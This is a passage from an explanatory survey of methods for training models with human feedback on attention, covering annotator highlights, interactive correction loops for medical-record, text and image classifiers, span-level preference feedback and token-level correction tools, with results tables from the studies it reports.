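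A low score can be due to the model rather than the annotator. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. The annotator marked these two words, but the model had not learned that they contradict each other. Scores also vary between models. In five of the six collections, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, than for much simpler classifiers, probably because RoBERTa makes more use of context.

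RoBERTa did better on three of the six collections when Carton and colleagues trained and tested it on the marked words alone instead of the full text. This suggests that a model could be more accurate if it could find those words itself. The result may overstate the possible gain, because annotators know the label when they mark a text, and their marks can reveal it. In e-SNLI, annotators marked almost 40 percent of the words when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 16 percent when the two were unrelated.

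Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency did not predict where the attention penalty would help, so it may not be a reliable way to judge in advance whether a set of marks is worth training on.

Annotators also disagree, so developers need a rule for combining their marks. Eilertsen and colleagues kept a word if at least half the annotators had marked it. On the same hate speech data, Kamp and colleagues compared keeping every word that any annotator had marked with keeping only the words that all of them had marked. Keeping every marked word mostly gave better classifiers. But Zhong and colleagues suspect that long marks caused their failure on the second collection. Its marks averaged more than four words, against fewer than two in the first, and included phrases such as "dissatisfaction over", where the network hardly needs "over". These findings are compatible, since marking more words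 could help a classifier find the right label while making its attention a less exact guide to the words it uses.

The instructions given to annotators also matter. The e-SNLI guidelines led annotators to leave some words unmarked if they appeared in both sentences, even when the answer depended on them. Nguyen and colleagues lost accuracy when they supervised attention with these marks, which they attribute to the missing words. Stacey and colleagues nevertheless gained accuracy from the same data. In a smaller test, the highlights alone raised BERT's accuracy by 0.52 points, the words from the written explanations by 0.46, and both together by 0.57.

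Faulty labels are harder to deal with, because annotators mark words to justify them. Eilertsen and colleagues asked two specialists to review 597 posts on which their model disagreed with the label, and they found problems with 335 of the labels. Without those posts, the model's F1 score rose from 0.682 to 0.796. But all the removed posts had counted as mistakes, so the score was bound to rise. A fair estimate would also require reviewing the posts on which the model and the label agreed.

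Developers with plenty of labelled examples may not need many of them marked. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, 100 marked examples, 4 to 7 percent of those available, gave about half the improvement that using all of them did. Marking a few examples in a large labelled set also worked better than training on only 200 examples, all of them marked.

For long documents, a program can choose the passages instead of a person. *EASE-TTT* (2026) describes a method that selects likely evidence for each question and briefly trains a language model to attend to it before the model answers. The training target puts most of the attention on the selected passages but leaves a little for the rest of the document. This remainder matters because if the program misses the passage with the answer, the training pulls attention away from that passage.

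## How can people correct attention in repeated rounds without marking everything?

Supervised attention normally needs human marks before training starts, so annotators spend much of their time on examples where the model's attention would have been fine without them. In an interactive loop, a program shows a person the model's attention on a few examples, the person accepts or rejects parts of it, and the program updates the model and then picks the next examples to show. Unlike a weight that someone drags in a translation tool, these corrections should also change how the model handles examples that nobody has looked at.

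### Correcting a model of medical records

Heo, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process*, built a loop for correcting attention in repeated rounds, but not for text. Their main data were 245,000 patient records from yearly check-ups at a hospital, with 34 variables such as height, haemoglobin and alcohol consumption. They used these to predict whether a patient would develop a certain disease in the following year. They also used video frames of people doing squats and records of house sales in New York.

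They started from RETAIN, a recurrent network with two sets of attention weights. Each year *t* gets a weight β, and each variable in that year gets a weight γ between −1 and 1. The prediction is

$$\hat y=h\Big(\sum_t \beta^{(t)}\,\big(\gamma^{(t)}\circ v^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

where *v* holds the year's measurements, the circle means multiplying entry by entry, and *h* is the output layer. The recurrent layers compute only the weights. The values they multiply come from that year's measurements alone, so a weight is a more direct control here than in the text classifiers of 2019, whose recurrent layers mixed words before the attention step.

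The annotator, a doctor, sees the weights as bars and marks each variable with 1 for "attend", 0 for "not attend" or −1 for "I don't know". The −1 option lets the doctor leave a variable undecided, whereas Stacey and colleagues' penalty treated every unmarked word as irrelevant.

### Absorbing corrections without retraining

Retraining after every round is slow, and a network that trains on a few corrections may fit those and get worse elsewhere. Heo and colleagues therefore designed an attention generator, the Neural Attention Process, that takes the corrections as an extra input. A recurrent network turns each corrected example *k* and its mask into a vector *r<sub>k</sub>* for each year. The program averages these vectors over all *K* corrected examples and draws a summary *z* from a normal distribution that depends on the average:

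$$\bar r^{(t)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^{(t)},\qquad z^{(t)}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(\bar r^{(t)}),\,\sigma^2(\bar r^{(t)})\big)$$

The generator then computes a patient's attention weights from the patient's own data and *z*.

In the first round, the generator still has to learn to use *z*. It trains on random subsets of the corrections, which teaches it to adapt to new ones. After that, a new correction changes the average, which changes the attention on every patient without changing any parameters. However, all the corrections have to fit into one summary per year, where conflicting ones may be hard to tell apart.

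### Choosing what to show

Heo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing examples. One estimates how the loss on badly predicted validation examples would change if a training example had been left out, which requires computationally intensive second derivatives for the network's parameters. The other runs the model several times with random variation and picks the examples whose predictions vary most. The two worked about equally well, so the second is the better choice because it takes less computation.

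The program also has to decide which variables to show first within an example. The best rule used a counterfactual score, which is the change in the prediction when a variable's attention is set to 0.

| Variable | Risk with its attention at 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Cholesterol | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Smoking | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The annotator sees age first. This ordering is good for finding variables that the model wrongly relies on, but poor for finding those it wrongly ignores. If smoking already gets almost no attention, switching it off changes almost nothing, so it ends up at the bottom of the list.

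In an example from Heo and colleagues, a model missed the heart disease risk of a 30-year-old woman who smoked. Physicians judged that it attended too much to her age and normal cholesterol levels, and too little to her smoking. By the second round of corrections, its attention had shifted from age to smoking and its prediction was right.

The next table gives the chance that a model ranks a random patient who developed the disease above one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For the second row, Heo and colleagues adapted the document-labelling tool from *AILA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2019).

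| | Heart failure | Cerebral infarction | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN, no corrections | 0.607 | 0.639 | 0.602 |
| Chosen examples, retraining after each round | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.619 |
| Random examples, no retraining | 0.641 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Chosen examples, no retraining | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

For squats, the full method raised accuracy from 84.3 to 86.9 percent. The gains are modest, and most of these scores varied by 0.01 to 0.03, so it is uncertain whether chosen examples beat random ones for any single disease. Choosing examples did save work; for heart failure, 100 chosen examples were about as useful as 400 random ones.

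Some of the improvement over RETAIN may come from the new generator rather than the corrections. With random examples, accuracy barely rose over four rounds, yet the final scores were well above RETAIN's. Heo and colleagues found that annotators answered faster when the program ordered the variables, and updates took less time than retraining. They give these times only in charts and don't state in the main text how many annotators took part.

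### Rounds of highlighting for text

Kanchinadam, Westpfahl and colleagues (2020) tested a similar loop on text in *Rationale-based Human-in-the-Loop via Supervised Attention*. In each round, the program picks the texts that the classifier labels with the least confidence, and a person labels them and highlights the reasons. The classifier then retrains with an attention penalty based on the highlights. People mark each text from scratch rather than correcting attention that the model has displayed.

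The researchers collected the labels and highlights beforehand and simulated the rounds, starting with 5 percent of the labels and adding 2 percent at a time. The scores below use the same measure as the medical ones, multiplied by 100.

| | 5% of labels | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention with highlights | 80.8 | 83.7 | 94.2 |
| Film reviews, attention without highlights | 71.6 | 73.8 | 82.5 |
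| Film reviews, linear classifier without highlights | 47.5 | 63.7 | 80.2 |
| Insurance claims, attention with highlights | 78.7 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| Insurance claims, attention without highlights | 44.8 | 46.3 | 73.9 |
| Insurance claims, linear classifier without highlights | 69.5 | 77.9 | 83.5 |

Highlights clearly helped with this set of film reviews. The apparently larger gain on insurance claims is mostly due to a weak baseline, since the network without highlights started out worse than guessing. A linear classifier without highlights had caught up by the time it had 20 percent of the labels. Kanchinadam and colleagues also tried choosing texts partly by how evenly the model spread its attention, but this worked no better than using its uncertainty about the label.

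Other researchers have reduced how much people need to mark. *REFER* (2023) reports that using half of the human highlights made a model's explanations about as plausible as using all of them. Joshi and colleagues replaced individual marks with published lists of emotional words. On film reviews from a collection the model hadn't trained on, an attention penalty based on the lists gave 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.2 percent with individual marks and 89.8 percent with no penalty. But on artificial sentences that test specific skills, most of their models trained with word lists did worse than the model without a penalty. Such lists also exist only for some tasks.

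### Correcting explanations in IFAN

*IFAN* (Mosca, Dementieva and colleagues, 2023) presents a website where people without technical skills can correct a text classifier. The site highlights the words that matter most according to LIME, which perturbs the text rather than using attention weights, and users edit the highlights. Their corrections train only the adapters, small layers inserted into each block of the model, so developers can switch the adapters off to get the original model back.

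In a case study, three annotators tried to reduce a small BERT's bias in judging whether posts about Jewish people were toxic. They corrected 24 posts that the model had misclassified, 12 with the highest confidence and 12 with the lowest. The program turned the edited phrases into 120 training samples and, in some versions, mixed them with 500 of the original posts.

| | F1 on all posts | Precision on posts about Jewish people |
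|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Confident mistakes, corrections alone | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Confident mistakes, mixed with original posts | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Unsure mistakes, corrections alone | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Unsure mistakes, mixed with original posts | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Training on corrections of confident mistakes alone ruined the classifier. Mixing in original posts prevented this, and precision for the group rose by 0.02. This is weak evidence of less bias, because a classifier can gain precision by flagging fewer posts, and Mosca and colleagues don't report how many toxic posts about the group it missed. They also didn't test whether training adapters on the 500 original posts alone would have the same effect. They warn that one or two people can strongly influence the model when there are few annotators.

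### Clicking on images

Another way to reduce the work is to make each correction easier. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*, worked with image classifiers that had learned shortcuts, such as recognising boats by the water around them. Their system shows a heat map of the regions that affected the classification, computed from gradients rather than attention weights. Users left-click where the classifier should focus and right-click regions to reject. Training then moves the centre of the heat map towards the left clicks and reduces the map's values in the rejected regions. A single centre is a crude target because, in a picture with boats on both sides, it could lie in the water between them.

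The system chooses images whose heat maps are typical of the collection, so that each correction addresses a common mistake. Sixteen students tried four versions for 45 minutes each, on pictures of boats and aeroplanes. Before their corrections, the classifier was right 81.14 percent of the time.

| Marking | Choice of images | Seconds per image | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing outlines | Random | 8.66 | 82.04 |
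| Clicking | Random | 6.68 | 82.17 |
| Drawing outlines | Typical heat maps | 7.32 | 83.08 |
| Clicking | Typical heat maps | 5.31 | 84.29 |

People took 39 percent less time to click on chosen images than to outline random ones. Choosing the images saved time even with the same marking method, apparently because the mistakes resembled one another and people recognised them faster. But the exact rule for choosing may matter little. In a separate test on boats, He and colleagues' rule reached 84.79 percent, an existing rule that picks varied images reached 84.68 percent, and random choice reached 82.98 percent.

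The corrections helped little with one shortcut, in which a classifier had learned to detect lipstick partly from eye make-up. Its accuracy on faces without heavy make-up rose only from 73.04 to 73.36 percent.

### Where to look and which answer is better

Developers usually train chatbots on a different kind of human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. Suppose a chatbot summarises a contract and leaves out the notice period. If a user prefers another summary that includes it, the reason could be the notice period, the tone or the length. Marking the notice clause in the contract shows the model where to look, but the model could still get the number of days wrong. Preference feedback acts directly on the answers and works whatever happens inside the model. A correction of attention is more specific, but the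 model's attention can change without changing its answer.

People can also mark parts of the answer itself. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, give reasons, and choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for only choosing the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before.

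Four people compared answers from the resulting models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. The original model scored 1383, the model trained on plain preferences scored 1465, and the model trained on the rewrites scored 1634. The rewrite model's 169-point lead over the plain-preference model corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons, though the margin of error runs from 4 to 247 points. Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better but hardly at all about the exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the disagreement over passages as variety rather than error, because nobody had to mark every fault.

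Some preference training also uses attention, but without human corrections. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a method that prompts the model to judge two answers and uses its attention during that judgment to set each token's weight.

### Token-level corrections for models that write text

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company StepFun, which is the closest recent work to a full correction loop for text-generating models. The tool colours every token of an answer by the probability the model gave it. The annotator finds the first wrong token and replaces it, often with one of the model's own alternatives. The model then discards the rest of the answer and continues from the correction. One annotator said that using the colours to check improbable tokens first made it faster to find mistakes.

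In a small trial, three annotators worked on 21 image descriptions. The median time per description was 330 seconds with onPanda and 681 with ordinary editing, partly because correcting an error once often stopped the model from repeating it. Ranking four answers took 336 seconds, but for 10 of the 21 prompts even the best answer wasn't good enough to train on. StepFun's annotators have since made about 388,000 corrections. In a separate test, two annotators chose exactly the same token as the place where an answer first goes wrong 31 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent expected by chance.

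Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training on these corrections improves a model. They plan to update the model with each batch of corrections before annotators start the next, but the display would still show probabilities, not attention.

No published system from 2025 or 2026 seems to complete the whole loop of displaying a text-generating model's attention, correcting it, updating the model and choosing the next cases. Several cover parts of it. *ChartGaze* (2025) trains a chart question-answering model to attend where people looked, but people don't correct the model's displayed attention. *TAB* (2024) lets users change an image caption by editing the captioning model's single attention head, but each edit affects only that caption. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), users edit the model's written reasoning and it answers again.

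Developers can also train a model on the edits people make to its text in their ordinary work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to do this and finds that none is always best. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies clinicians' edits to medical notes, cautions against assuming that every edit is a suitable training example.
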